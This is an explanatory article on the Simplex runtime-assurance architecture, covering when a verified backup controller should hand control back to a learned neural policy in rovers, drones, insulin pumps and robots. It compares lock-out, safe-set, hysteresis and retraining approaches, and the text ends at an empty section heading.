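# Conditions for returning control from a backup controller to a learned policy

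## How a backup controller takes over, and why returning control needs its own rule

Many drones, vehicles and robots run on a learned policy, a controller (usually a neural network) that engineers train on examples or by trial and error instead of writing its rules by hand. A learned policy can outperform a hand-written controller, but it is usually too complex to prove safe. Runtime assurance methods let engineers use such a controller anyway by monitoring the machine as it runs and overriding dangerous commands.

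The best-known of these methods is the Simplex architecture, which consists of two controllers and a switch. The learned policy normally controls the machine, and the backup is a controller simple enough for engineers to verify or at least trust. The switch gives the backup control whenever the policy's next command would take the machine to a state from which the backup could no longer save it. This handover is called the forward switch. The system also needs a return rule, which papers usually call the reverse switching condition, to determine when and on what evidence the learned policy regains control after the danger has passed.

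Simplex was developed before the neural networks it now guards. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) gave an early account of it. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) presented it as a way to upgrade control software while the system keeps running, using a semiconductor manufacturing process as an example. The untrusted part was then a new version of the software. If it misbehaved, it probably had a bug, and the original designs left the new version disabled until a person re-enabled it.

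A learned policy may work well nearly everywhere and fail in a few situations, so one bad command is weak evidence that the whole controller is faulty. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) ran a simulated rover from 10,000 random starting points, with the policy retraining along the way, and the backup took over in 456 of the runs. They also noted how little work there was on returning control. The question has since become more pressing. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose Simplex as the runtime safety layer for vehicles and drones that incorporate foundation models, which are large general-purpose networks that process language and images.

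### What the backup can rescue

Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025) explain in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* that the backup's safety proof holds only if the backup starts from a state it can handle. A state is the list of numbers that describes the machine at one moment, such as a rover's position, heading, speed and sensor readings. The set of states that the backup can handle is the recoverable region.

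Phan and colleagues define this region as the largest set R that contains no unsafe states and that the machine cannot leave in one time step while the backup is in control. If f(s, a) is the state that follows state s under command a, β(s) is the backup's command in s, and U is the set of unsafe states, then R ∩ U = ∅, and s ∈ R implies f(s, β(s)) ∈ R. Because the second property applies again after every step, a machine that starts in R stays safe for as long as the backup is in control.

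"Recoverable" is stricter than "safe". A car one metre from a wall at motorway speed has not crashed yet, but braking can no longer stop it in time. Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues (2020) make the same point about groups of robots in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, where the recoverable region has to allow for inertia so that the backup has time to act.

Phan and colleagues simulate a disc-shaped rover that has to reach a target through a field of 12 round obstacles, with 32 distance sensors around its edge. Its top speed is 0.8 m/s and it can brake at 1.6 m/s². The backup begins by braking at full power, which stops the rover from speed v within v²/3.2 metres, or 0.2 m from top speed. The designers also require 0.2 m of clearance after the stop and allow 0.01 m for anything that protrudes between two sensor beams. A state is therefore recoverable if the nearest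 obstacle is at least 0.21 + v²/3.2 metres away, which is 0.41 m at top speed.

The controllers act in steps of 0.1 s. At each step the policy outputs a command, and the switch logic simulates the rover for one step under that command. If the simulated state violates the formula, the switch logic does not send the command to the motors and the backup takes over. At top speed the rover covers 0.08 m per step, so if the policy keeps driving straight at an obstacle, the backup takes over 0.49 m from it at the earliest and 0.41 m at the latest, depending on where the steps fall.

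Instead of simulating, the switch logic can run this check by computing the reachable set, meaning all the states the machine could be in one step later, and testing whether any of them lies outside the region. A method that needs less computation shrinks the region by the largest movement possible in one step and switches as soon as the machine leaves the smaller region.

All of these checks rely on a model of the machine, and real machines differ from their models. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this difference in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. Their delivery robot had to stay within 1 m of its path while they injected faults into the controller being guarded. In 4,000 simulated runs that used the same equations as the safety proof, a one-step check kept the robot within 0.982 m. On the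 physical robot, the one-step check failed with every choice of backup, and in one case the robot strayed 11.44 m. Looking 15 steps (0.75 s) ahead kept every deviation below 0.69 m. In practice, the switch to the backup has to come well before the last moment the model allows.

### Why one threshold cannot serve both directions

The obvious return rule reuses the forward limit and lets the policy drive whenever the state is recoverable. Suppose the backup takes over at the last moment, with the rover moving at 0.8 m/s and 0.41 m from an obstacle straight ahead. After one step of full braking, the rover has slowed to 0.64 m/s and travelled 0.072 m, which leaves it 0.338 m from the obstacle. The limit at the new speed is 0.21 + 0.64²/3.2, which is also 0.338 m. The rover stays exactly on the limit after every further step, because the limit is the braking curve plus a constant.

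The table covers the rover's motion until it stops. The last two columns show what would happen if the policy regained control at that moment and accelerated at full power for one step.

| Time since takeover | Speed | Distance to obstacle (equal to the limit) | Distance after one step of acceleration | Distance needed at the new speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0.64 m/s | 0.338 m | 0.266 m | 0.410 m |
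| 0.2 s | 0.48 m/s | 0.282 m | 0.226 m | 0.338 m |
| 0.3 s | 0.32 m/s | 0.242 m | 0.202 m | 0.282 m |
| 0.4 s | 0.16 m/s | 0.218 m | 0.194 m | 0.242 m |
| 0.5 s | 0 m/s | 0.210 m | 0.202 m | 0.218 m |

A rule that returned control as soon as the state was recoverable would hand the rover back after 0.1 s. If the policy still accelerated, and the forward check also covered its first command after a return, the check would block that command and the backup would take over again. The same would happen in every row. A more cautious policy would do little better, because at the limit of recoverable states, any braking weaker than full power carries the rover past the limit. The handovers could continue even after the rover stops, because a policy with fixed weights and no randomness gives the same command in the same state and would keep commanding the rover toward the obstacle.

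Engineers call such rapid, repeated switching chattering. Maderbacher and colleagues use the same test for switching in both directions. In each control cycle, the policy acts if its command keeps the system in the recoverable region, and otherwise the backup acts. In their simulation of two connected water tanks, one controller held the inflow constantly high, which caused "rapid switching" once the tanks were nearly full. The backup prevented an overflow, but only by repeatedly closing the valve. Chattering can do more harm on a moving machine. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, warn that alternating between two controllers can make a system unstable if the designers do not handle the switching properly.

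The usual remedy is to make the condition for returning control stricter than the condition for switching to the backup, leaving a gap called the hysteresis band. Phan and colleagues returned control to the policy only when the nearest obstacle was at least 0.81 m away, about twice the distance that triggers the backup at top speed. Nesti and colleagues used a much wider gap on a physical pendulum, a pole that a motorised arm has to keep upright. They computed an index that is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the region they estimated the backup could handle. The backup takes over when the index reaches 1 and keeps control until it falls below 0.1, a value they chose by experiment.

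### What it costs never to hand back

The widest possible band would safely keep the backup in control for good, but backups tend to be poor at the machine's actual job because engineers keep them simple enough to prove properties about them. A rover whose backup only brakes ends its mission 0.21 m from an obstacle. After stopping the rover, the backup that Phan and colleagues built picks a safe heading at random, turns the rover and drives off. This gets the rover away from the obstacle but doesn't aim it at the target. In a simulated race car, Maderbacher and colleagues use a backup that steers to the centre line, turns parallel to the road and stops, so the car would never finish a lap if the backup stayed in control.

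The clearest case is an insulin pump for people with type 1 diabetes, which Phan and colleagues also simulated. No command can undo an overdose of insulin, so the backup can only switch the pump off. That is the right response when blood sugar is about to fall too low, but keeping the pump off permanently would leave the patient untreated.

Returning control late causes a milder form of the same problem. In the earlier study *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) simulated a robot on a square track with sharp corners. The learned policy alone averaged 0.730 m/s but strayed up to 1.375 m from the path, beyond the 1 m limit. The backup alone averaged 0.490 m/s. Under Simplex, the robot stayed within 0.708 m of the path but averaged only 0.492 m/s, barely faster than the backup alone. The researchers attribute this to a small recoverable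 region, which triggered takeovers early, and a compulsory wait of 12.45 s before each return. On a gently curving track, where the policy did not need the backup, the combined system was almost as fast as the policy alone (0.543 m/s against 0.544 m/s).

Returning control also makes the backup easier to build. Phan and colleagues argue that if the learned policy will soon be back in control, the backup does not have to be good at the task, so its designers can concentrate on safety.

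### How to compare return rules

Experimenters measure safety violations, the number of handovers, the length of each takeover, the share of time under the learned policy, and how fast the machine does its task. No single measure is enough. A backup that never gives up control has no safety violations and only one handover, but it leaves the policy in control for almost none of the time. The single-threshold rule returns control at every opportunity, which gives the policy a larger share of the time but causes many handovers.

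Violations are the most important of these and the hardest to attribute. In one series on a circular path, Jäger and colleagues' physical robot had six takeovers, averaging 5.3 s, and two violations when the forward check looked one step ahead. When the check looked ten steps ahead, the robot had 28 takeovers, averaging 3.1 s, and no violations. The robot was safer with more takeovers, but the improvement came from the longer forward check, not the return rule. The counts are only roughly comparable because the number of injected faults varied between 5 and 10.

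The length of a takeover depends heavily on the policy and the backup. In the 456 rover runs that needed rescue in 2019, the backup was in charge for 70,974 steps in total, an average of nearly 16 s per run. When the 2026 delivery robot ran a policy trained to imitate a human driver, it needed about one takeover per run on a city course, and the longest lasted 1.05 s. The machines and tasks differ, and the robot completed only three such runs.

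Maderbacher and colleagues treat safety as a hard requirement and, within it, try to keep the learned policy in control for as large a share of the time as possible. Task speed should be measured separately, because a policy can be faster than its backup and still add almost nothing to the speed of the combined system, as the square track shows.

Methods for returning control differ mainly in the evidence they require. A lock-out keeps the policy disabled until a person or a repair clears it. A safe-set check returns control once the machine is so far inside the recoverable region that no command from the policy could endanger it within the next few steps. A prediction rule simulates the learned policy from the current state and returns control only if the policy would not soon trigger another switch to the backup. A waiting rule keeps the backup in charge for a minimum time, called the dwell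 time, so that the machine can settle before the next switch. Blending and command correction avoid a full handover. Blending mixes the two controllers' commands, while command correction changes the policy's command only as far as safety requires.

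## Keeping the policy locked out until a person or a repair clears it

The oldest rule for returning control is manual and comes from the Simplex designs of the late 1990s, including the one by Seto and colleagues. A controller that failed stayed off "until it is manually re-enabled", as Phan and colleagues put it, no matter how safe the machine's state became.

In 1995, Sha and colleagues described a way to lock out faulty software. A subsystem could include a safety unit, a trusted controller that handled all communication between the untrusted software and the rest of the system, so it could lock faulty software in a safe state. In a version with three computers, one led while the other two checked its behaviour against a model. If a majority detected a violation, they "impeached" the leader within twice the group's longest sampling period. Another computer then took the lead, and the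 group continued as a pair.

New software first ran on live inputs while the old version stayed in control, and the system monitored the new version's output without using it. Once that output had settled, the system switched the new version on and the old one off. If the switch failed, the old version resumed control.

This kind of lock-out suited factories. Sha and colleagues describe a line manager who resisted an improved process because the last change to the control code had stopped production. With Simplex, that manager could have fallen back on the software that ran the plant the day before, so the plant would have lost only the improvement during a lock-out. The backup for a learned policy is usually a much poorer substitute, so locking out the policy needs a stronger justification.

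### Why a takeover might justify a lock-out

A machine can return to a safe state before the cause of the trouble is fixed. Phan and colleagues point out that an insulin controller can perform badly because the patient's body differs from the model used in training. Blood sugar may recover while the pump is off, but the mismatch remains, so the policy is likely to repeat its mistake.

Some faults don't show up in the machine's state. Nesti and colleagues run learned components on a general-purpose operating system and isolate the safety-critical functions from it, partly for security. If an intruder tampered with the policy, engineers could not tell from the rover's distance to the nearest obstacle.

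How strongly a takeover counts against the policy depends on how often a sound policy triggers one. Suppose that 1% of runs take place in conditions the policy can't handle, and that the backup takes over in 90% of those runs and in 5% of the others. (The 5% is close to the rover's 456 takeover runs in 10,000.) One run with a takeover raises the chance that the conditions are bad from 1% to about 15%, and a second in the same conditions raises it to about 77%. So a single takeover is a reason for suspicion, but repeated takeovers probably mean the policy can't handle the conditions. The calculation overstates the evidence because it treats the runs as independent, but one awkward obstacle can cause takeovers in both runs even if the policy is sound.

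A one-way switch also shortens the safety argument. The backup takes over inside the recoverable region, and its own proof covers the rest of the mission. Because the machine switches at most once per mission, it cannot chatter between controllers, and engineers don't have to analyse how the two behave when they alternate.

However, that proof covers only the dangers that the designers wrote into it. For the insulin pump, Phan and colleagues call a state recoverable if blood sugar will never fall below 4 mmol/L with the pump off. This definition omits the safe range's upper limit of 11 mmol/L, so a permanent lock-out would satisfy the guarantee even if blood sugar rose far above that limit.

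### Who re-engages the system under existing rules

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping in passenger and light goods vehicles, where the vehicle steers and controls its own speed for long periods. It defines this as "a system which is activated by the driver" and limits its use to speeds up to 130 km/h, on roads that bar pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic.

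The car issues a transition demand to ask the driver to take control. If the driver does not respond, the system "shall perform a minimum risk manoeuvre", which can mean stopping the car. The driver is therefore the main backup and, under the definition, also the person who activates the system. Activation by the driver is a weaker form of clearance than a repair, because a driver can activate a lane-keeping system without fixing anything.

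UN Regulation No. 157 also distinguishes handovers by their cause. A planned event is one the system knows about in advance, such as a motorway exit. Unplanned events include roadworks, bad weather and missing lane markings. Failures of the system or the vehicle are defined separately. A motorway exit is not evidence of a fault in the automation, and bad weather is a reason to keep the automation off only while it lasts. A lock-out that ignored the cause would treat these events the same way as failures. The regulation is still changing, and the amendments listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 157* include a supplement, adopted in 2025, on the terms for the system's status after an engine start.

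*Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2021), from the standards body ASTM, covers unmanned aircraft that have a "complex function", which can be a learned controller, and a "recovery function", the backup. A person may fill either role. When a monitor detects misbehaviour, it "disengages the complex function and initiates a recovery function".

The 2017 edition included a principle close to a lock-out rule, which was that repeated use of the recovery function in a single mission "may be considered an indication of improper Complex Function performance". Like the calculation above, it treats repetition as the warning sign. But the wording is permissive and the principle itself prescribes no consequence, so a manufacturer could disable the function, investigate after landing or do nothing. Another principle in the same list was that manufacturers should minimise false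 triggers, because they undermine users' confidence and make operations less efficient.

### Retraining the policy while the backup drives

A person can clear a policy only if someone is available, and re-enabling the same network does not change how it behaves. Phan and colleagues therefore change the policy while the backup is in control. Their method uses reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts a policy to collect more of a numerical reward.

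While the backup drives, the policy runs in shadow mode: it receives the current state and computes a command, but the command never reaches the motors. The software adds a little random noise to the command, so that the samples cover more possibilities, and simulates one time step to find out where the command would have taken the machine. It then assigns a reward. For the rover, the reward is:

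- −20,000 if the command would have triggered a forward switch;
- +10,000 if the rover would have reached the target;
- −1 − 20d otherwise, where d is the distance to the target in metres.

The penalty for an unrecoverable command is about 140 times the penalty for one ordinary step at the far corner of the starting area. At every step, whichever controller is driving, the software records the state, command, next state and reward as one sample. New samples gradually replace the older ones in a pool of a million, which initial training has already filled. The software updates the network only while the backup is in charge.

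The backup's commands never enter the pool. Phan and colleagues warn that a policy trained on them would learn to imitate the backup and could lose its performance. They also used a simulated cart that balances a pole to test whether a policy can learn from safe commands alone. They trained policies for a million steps with each of two algorithms. In one version, they replaced every unrecoverable command with the backup's command and trained on the replacement. These policies issued an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs, after about 15 steps on average. In the other version, they kept the unrecoverable command as a sample and penalised it, and the policies completed all 1,000 runs.

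The rover study produced about 71,000 updates, one for each step the backup spent in control. The researchers then ran each version of the policy from the same 1,000 starting points without a backup, ending each run at the first unrecoverable command or after 500 steps. For comparison, they also continued the original policy's ordinary training.

| Version of the policy | Runs with an unrecoverable command | Runs out of time | Runs that reached the target |
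|---|---|---|---|
| After initial training | 100 | 35 | 865 |
| 20,000 shadow-mode updates | 79 | 49 | 872 |
| 50,000 shadow-mode updates | 43 | 50 | 907 |
| About 71,000 shadow-mode updates | 8 | 22 | 970 |
| 71,000 more steps of ordinary training | 108 | 224 | 668 |
| 1 million more steps of ordinary training | 108 | 78 | 814 |
| 3 million more steps of ordinary training | 78 | 43 | 879 |

About 71,000 updates in shadow mode improved the policy far more than 3 million further steps of ordinary training. Phan and colleagues attribute the difference to shadow mode gathering samples near the places where the policy has just failed, whereas ordinary training starts each run at a random point.

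The insulin study started with a worse policy but gave a clearer result. The researchers deliberately stopped the initial training early, and the policy reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 test runs. They then ran it 10,000 times with the backup and retraining. The backup took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none after that. The retrained policy, tested alone, reached no unrecoverable states in 1,000 runs. This shows that retraining can fix a bad policy, but it is weaker evidence that retraining can remove the last rare faults from a good one. The researchers also report 61 updates, which is hard to reconcile with 250 takeovers and one update per step of backup control.

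Both studies date from 2019 and used only simulation. The rover's 12 obstacles stood in the same places during training, retraining and testing, so the updates could have fitted the policy to that one course. The researchers say that the policy copes well, though imperfectly, with random courses, but give no figures for how the retrained version performs on them.

The simulator also predicted the effect of each shadow-mode command perfectly, because the same equations governed the rover. Real machines don't behave exactly as their models predict, as the failure of Jäger and colleagues' one-step check on a physical robot showed. A retraining scheme that used such a check to decide which commands to penalise could reward dangerous ones.

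### Learning from the backup's interventions

The basic method in *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2020) runs the policy and the backup together, records the resulting safe trajectories and trains the policy to reproduce them. It repeats this until the backup no longer intervenes. The method needs access to the network's weights but not to its original training data.

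This teaches the policy some of the backup's poor driving. Zhou and colleagues bound the extra cost for a run of H steps, assuming that each step costs between 0 and 1 and that the original policy was the best possible for its task. If ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃ are the probabilities that the backup overrides the policy in at least one, two and three states of a run, the extra cost is at most ε₁H + ε₂(H − 1) + ε₃H(H − 1)/2. They conclude that the cost can grow with the square of the run's length, but only the bound can grow that way, because a run that costs at most 1 per step costs at most H in total. With 400 steps, the last term alone exceeds H once ε₃ passes about 0.5%, so the bound is informative only when overrides are rare.

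The improved repair method looks for new trajectories that satisfy the safety rule while staying as close as possible to what the original policy would have done, then trains the policy on them. Both the basic and improved methods were tested in a driving simulator, on a roundabout with a frictionless patch of road. Under the original policy, which had a target speed of 8 m/s, the car slid out of its lane. With the backup's help it returned to the lane, but its speed fell to a low of 1.2 m/s. After the basic repair, the policy no longer needed the backup, and the car's lowest speed was 2.4 m/s and its average distance from the middle of the lane was 1.1 m. After the improved repair, the lowest speed was 5.2 m/s and the average distance was 0.63 m.

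After the slippery patch was removed, the policy from the basic repair steered too far inwards and briefly crossed the inner edge of the lane, possibly because it had learned to expect a skid there. The policy from the improved repair stayed in its lane. A repair made during a temporary fault can cause a new fault once conditions return to normal, so a clearance test should cover ordinary conditions as well as the ones that caused the takeover.

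This experiment was also run in simulation, which could be paused while the backup computed a solution. Each solution took 0.39 s on average, 13 times the 0.03 s between commands, so the backup would have been too slow for a real car.

### How much testing would clear a repaired policy

Neither study locks the policy out until it passes a demanding test. In the rover study, the policy regained control once the rover was far enough from every obstacle, whether or not the updates had fixed the fault. Updates don't improve everything at once. After 20,000 updates, more runs timed out than before retraining, and the average reward was lower. A retrained network is in effect a new version of the software, which Sha and colleagues would have run under observation before giving it control.

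Zhou and colleagues end the basic repair when the backup makes no intervention in a batch of runs. The batch was 20 runs in a simple test with a car climbing a hill, and 10 in the driving simulator. Ten clean runs are weak evidence, because a policy that needed the backup in a quarter of its runs would still pass about one time in 18. To be 95% confident that the true share of runs needing the backup is below 0.1%, engineers need about 3,000 clean runs with the network's weights frozen, because every further update changes the policy they are testing. That many runs are easy in a simulator but could take weeks on a physical robot, which is a practical reason to run most of the test in simulation and a much smaller check on the robot.

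### Harmless and false takeovers

The main objection to a lock-out is that it discards the policy after takeovers that reveal no fault. Forward checks are cautious by design. The rover's check, for instance, uses the distance to the nearest obstacle in any direction. A rover passing an obstacle at top speed with 0.40 m to spare on one side fails the 0.41 m limit, even if its path would never touch the obstacle. The backup then takes over, and the policy stays locked out for the rest of the mission.

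How much a lock-out limits use of the policy depends on how often takeovers happen. At the rover's rate, a lock-out would have removed the policy in about one run in 22. On the 2026 delivery robot's city course, with about one takeover per run, it would have left the backup in charge for the rest of a typical run because of an intervention that took about a second at most.

Simplex researchers came to treat permanent lock-out as a defect. In *Real-time reachability for verified simplex design* (2016), Johnson, Bak and colleagues, including Lui Sha, one of Simplex's originators, wrote that the switch should guarantee safety and use the untrusted controller as much as possible. Locking out the policy permanently after every takeover meets the first aim but not the second.

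A lock-out is easier to defend when it depends on the cause or the number of takeovers. A crashed program or a sign of tampering justifies one immediately, because moving the machine won't fix either. For ordinary takeovers, engineers could wait for a repeat. With the rates assumed earlier, a lock-out after the first run with a takeover would disable a sound policy in 5% of runs. Requiring takeovers in two consecutive runs would disable it in only 0.25% of pairs of runs, and would still lock out a policy that can't handle its conditions in 81% of pairs. But it would allow one more run with a policy that may be faulty. The count should also exclude repeats at the same obstacle, which may show only that the forward check is too strict there.

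## Returning control when the state is safe whatever the policy does

When a takeover does not justify a lock-out, the system needs a rule for returning control while the machine is still running. A safe-set check considers only the machine's state. The policy may be as faulty as it was at the takeover, but for a short time it can't make the machine unsafe, because the check already allows for the worst command the policy could send.

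Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) built such a rule into *SOTER*, a programming framework for robots, and proved it safe. They wrote that earlier methods lacked a "principled and safe way" to switch back. Their main example is a city-patrolling drone, which they tested in simulation and on real hardware.

### SOTER's two sets and its clock

A SOTER programmer supplies the policy, the backup, two sets of states and a time period Δ. The larger set is the safe set. The backup must be able to keep the machine in the safe set indefinitely from any state in it, so the safe set is a recoverable region under another name. The smaller set, the return set, lies inside the safe set.

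The switch logic runs once every Δ seconds:

- If the backup is in control and the state is in the return set, the policy takes over.
- If the policy is in control and some commands could take the machine out of the safe set within 2Δ, the backup takes over.
- Otherwise nothing changes.

"Some commands" includes any commands the motors could receive, however unlikely the policy is to send them. The programmer must therefore choose the return set so that no commands can take the machine from any state in it out of the safe set within 2Δ.

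The look-ahead is two periods long because up to Δ can pass before the next check detects the danger, and up to Δ more can pass before the backup sends its first command. The second delay arises because the backup runs on its own clock. In the paper's sample module, the policy sends a command every 10 ms, the backup sends one every 60 ms, and the switch logic runs every 150 ms, so the look-ahead is 0.3 s.

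Every SOTER module starts with the backup in control, so the return rule also determines when the policy first takes control.

### The safety proof

Desai and colleagues prove that the machine never leaves the safe set by proving something slightly stronger. At every moment, either the backup is in control and the state is in the safe set, or the policy is in control and no commands could take the machine out of the safe set within Δ. Four things can happen at a check:

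- The backup keeps control. By assumption, it never lets the machine leave the safe set.
- The backup hands over to the policy. The state is in the return set, so no commands can take the machine out within 2Δ. The next check comes after Δ at the latest, and until then there is always at least Δ to spare.
- The policy hands over to the backup. Some commands could now take the machine out within 2Δ. But the stronger statement held until this moment, so none can do it within Δ. The backup runs at least once in that time and keeps the machine safe from then on.
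- The policy keeps control. The check has just passed, so there is 2Δ to spare, as after a return.

The third case works only if the backup runs on time. In a long simulated stress test, the drone crashed when the backup did not.

The proof relies only on the policy running at least once every Δ and sending commands from a known set. The main advantage of a state-only rule is therefore that engineers can replace the network, or retrain it while the backup drives as Phan and colleagues do, without redoing the proof. The rule is cautious, though, because the forward switch also triggers when only an absurd command would be dangerous. Desai and colleagues note that checking only the commands the actual policy would send is more precise, but that the policy would then no longer be a black box.

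### Making sure that return happens

A backup that parked the machine just inside the safe set and never moved it again would satisfy the whole proof. To rule this out, the framework adds a liveness condition, a guarantee that something good eventually happens. From every state in the safe set, the backup must bring the machine into the return set within a finite time and keep it there for at least Δ. The machine has to stay that long because the switch logic checks the state only once per period, so crossing the return set between two checks would not return control to the policy.

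(The printed formula for this condition is too strong. It covers every state the machine passes through up to some time T, including the one it starts in, which would put the entire safe set inside the return set. The sentence that follows the formula in the paper gives the intended meaning.)

A rover backup that only brakes is safe but fails this condition, because the rover never gets far enough from the obstacles for control to be returned. Phan and colleagues' backup, which drives away after stopping, satisfies it as long as the rover can reach a spot with enough room around it. The condition also requires only that the time be finite, so it would allow a backup that took an hour.

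### Larger return sets and more switching

Δ and the return set determine how much of the time each controller is in control. A large Δ pushes both boundaries away from the obstacles, so the slower backup drives through more of the space. A small Δ and a large return set give the policy more time, but Desai and colleagues warn that this combination may also cause more switching, because the gap between the two boundaries narrows. They leave the choice of Δ and the return set to the programmer.

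The drone's return set is as large as the proof allows. It contains every state from which no commands can take the drone out of the safe set within 2Δ. The forward switch fires in exactly the remaining states, so the hysteresis band has zero width. The proof then guarantees the policy only one period of control after each return. In one of the plotted flights, the backup took over several times.

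Suppose the forward check looks f periods ahead, and the return set contains only states from which no commands can leave the safe set within r periods. The policy then keeps control for at least r − f + 1 periods after a return. For the drone, r and f were both 2, which guarantees one period. With f fixed, each further guaranteed period requires increasing r by one, which shrinks the return set.

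### A battery that has to recharge

The same scheme works for quantities other than position. The drone's battery module treats any charge above zero as safe, and its backup is a planner that lands the drone. Let b be the current charge, c the most charge the drone could use in 2Δ under any commands, and T the charge needed to land from the greatest height the drone can reach. The backup takes over when b − c < T, and the policy regains control only when b is above 85%.

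If landing took 10% of the charge and the worst-case use in 2Δ were 2%, the backup would take over at 12%, and the band would be 73 percentage points wide. Desai and colleagues don't derive the figure of 85%, and the safety proof would still hold with a much lower one. But a drone that returned control at 13% would have to land again almost as soon as it took off. A battery's band needs to be wide enough to provide the charge for a useful flight.

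Strictly, a safe set of all charge levels above zero is too large, because no backup can land a high-flying drone on 1% of its charge. The term T in the forward check corrects this by reserving enough charge for the landing. The liveness condition is harder to meet, because landing doesn't charge the battery. *SOTER on ROS* (Shivakumar, Torfah and colleagues, 2020), a later version for widely used robot software, deals with this by having the backup drive the robot to its charging station.

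Their version also changes the switch logic to check the next Δ waypoints of the robot's current plan, where Δ is now a number of waypoints, instead of everything the robot could do. A drone that looked two waypoints ahead stayed farther from the walls than one that looked one ahead. This check takes very little computation, but it now depends on the policy, because it is reliable only to the extent that the robot follows its plan.

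### The hysteresis band on the rover

Phan and colleagues use a state-only return rule for the rover. To the forward limit at top speed, 0.41 m, they add the distance the rover could cover in five steps of 0.1 s at that speed:

5 × 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.01 = 0.81 m

If the policy regains control at this distance and drives straight at the obstacle, the rover covers at most 0.4 m in five steps, so it is still at least 0.41 m away and the backup can still stop it. The forward check looks one step ahead, so it can't trigger until those five steps are over. The band therefore guarantees the policy at least half a second of control.

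Between the two limits, whichever controller is active stays active. When a rover is 0.6 m from an obstacle, the policy keeps control if it drove the rover there, and the backup keeps control if it is still driving the rover away.

The table shows how the required clearance grows with the length of the guarantee. The last column uses the actual speed of a rover that starts from rest and accelerates at 1.6 m/s², instead of assuming top speed.

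| Steps of guaranteed control | Time | Clearance needed at top speed | Clearance needed from rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 s | 0.49 m | 0.226 m |
| 2 | 0.2 s | 0.57 m | 0.274 m |
| 5 | 0.5 s | 0.81 m | 0.61 m |
| 10 | 1 s | 1.21 m | 1.01 m |
| 20 | 2 s | 2.01 m | 1.81 m |

Phan and colleagues apply the top-speed limit of 0.81 m at every speed. The policy could take back control of a stopped rover at 0.61 m with the same guarantee, so the fixed limit requires up to 0.2 m more clearance than necessary. This could matter a good deal in a cluttered field. If the rover is in a passage where it never has 0.81 m of clearance, the backup stays in control after a single takeover until it finds a way out, although the policy could have driven through.

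*A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) gives a general version of the argument for systems that switch between two modes. Under its assumptions, a hysteresis band sets a minimum time between switches. The band's width may vary with the state, as in the last column of the table, provided it never falls below a fixed value.

Phan and colleagues also give a general formula for rules of this kind, and it contains a mistake. The idea is to return control when the current state s is more than some distance ε from every state that would trigger the forward switch. The formula as printed takes the supremum of those distances, which is the distance to the farthest such state. A rover 0.42 m from one obstacle would then pass the test easily if there were another obstacle on the far side of the field. The distance to a set is the distance to its nearest member, so the formula needs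 an infimum:

return control in s if inf { d(s, s′) : the forward switch would fire in s′ } > ε

Here d measures the distance between two states. The rover's own rule uses the nearest obstacle, so the mistake doesn't affect it. The general formula also defines the triggering states by the command the current policy would send in each of them, so retraining the policy moves the boundary. The rover's rule assumes the worst command, so its boundary doesn't change with retraining.

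### Returning control inside a certified ellipsoid

Jäger and colleagues' 2026 design returns control once the backup has nearly finished bringing their delivery robot back to the path. For this purpose, the robot's state is its sideways distance from the path and the angle between its heading and the path. The backup steers towards a point further along the path. Its region of attraction is the set of states from which it is sure to bring both the distance and the angle back towards zero, and the researchers count only the part from which the robot also stays within 1 m of the path.

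They compute this region before the robot moves, in two stages. The first stage finds a small core, an ellipse around the point where both errors are zero. Inside the ellipse, any two nearby trajectories under the backup draw closer together. The software verifies this on small boxes of states for every path curvature the robot might meet. The ellipse is defined by a Lyapunov function V(x) = xᵀPx, an energy-like quantity that falls as the robot settles, where x is the pair of errors and the matrix P sets the ellipse's shape. The edge of the ellipse is where V equals a constant c, and the software searches for the largest c it can verify.

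In the second stage, the software divides the states around the ellipse into cells and computes every possible motion from each cell over the next 3.5 s. It keeps a cell if all those motions stay within 1 m of the path and end in the ellipse. The cells it keeps, sorted by path curvature, form the much larger region that the forward switch uses. Verifying one backup took about 100 minutes on a laptop.

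The return rule uses only the ellipse. The policy regains control when V(x) ≤ αc, where α is between 0 and 1. Because V grows with the square of the errors, an α of 0.8 moves the boundary inward by about 11% in every direction. The test takes a few multiplications, and the whole decision logic took 0.028 ms on average in a control cycle of 50 ms. Nesti and colleagues' pendulum rule has the same form, but its threshold is a fraction of the whole estimated region, whereas Jäger and colleagues take α as a fraction of an ellipse that already lies well inside that region.

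The gap between the ellipse and the larger region provides one margin, and α adds a second. The researchers introduced α to stop chattering at the ellipse's edge, and they expect it to matter most for regions that are not symmetric around the target. Their robot's region is symmetric, and varying α from 0.8 to 1 had no systematic effect on how well the robot kept to its path. They list as an open question whether α is needed at all, given the room the larger region leaves. They also argue that the ellipse makes a compulsory waiting time unnecessary.

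SOTER calculates its return set from what the policy could do next, but the ellipse is not calculated that way. The combined algorithm sends the policy's first command after a return to the motors without a forward check. The robot can turn at up to 6.5 rad/s and drive at up to 1.5 m/s, so in one control period of 0.05 s that command could turn it by about 19° and move it 7.5 cm. The return rule does not test whether the ellipse is further than that from the edge of the larger region. It probably is on this robot, because in the simulations that matched the safety proof, the backup took over at about 0.4 m from the path on average. Designers would have to check this margin on another machine.

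A return set this close to the centre also depends heavily on how well the backup can reach it. On physical circular tracks, with a 15-step forward check, the backup tuned for higher speed took an average of 2.0 s to return control on the gentlest curve and 12.7 s on the sharpest. The slower backup took 2.2 s and 2.8 s on the same curves. Each average comes from only 4 to 8 takeovers, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the researchers also report that getting back into the ellipse is harder on sharper curves. Their design can switch backups during a recovery, but only to one with a shorter worst-case recovery time, which prevents chattering.

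### Return conditions based on barrier values

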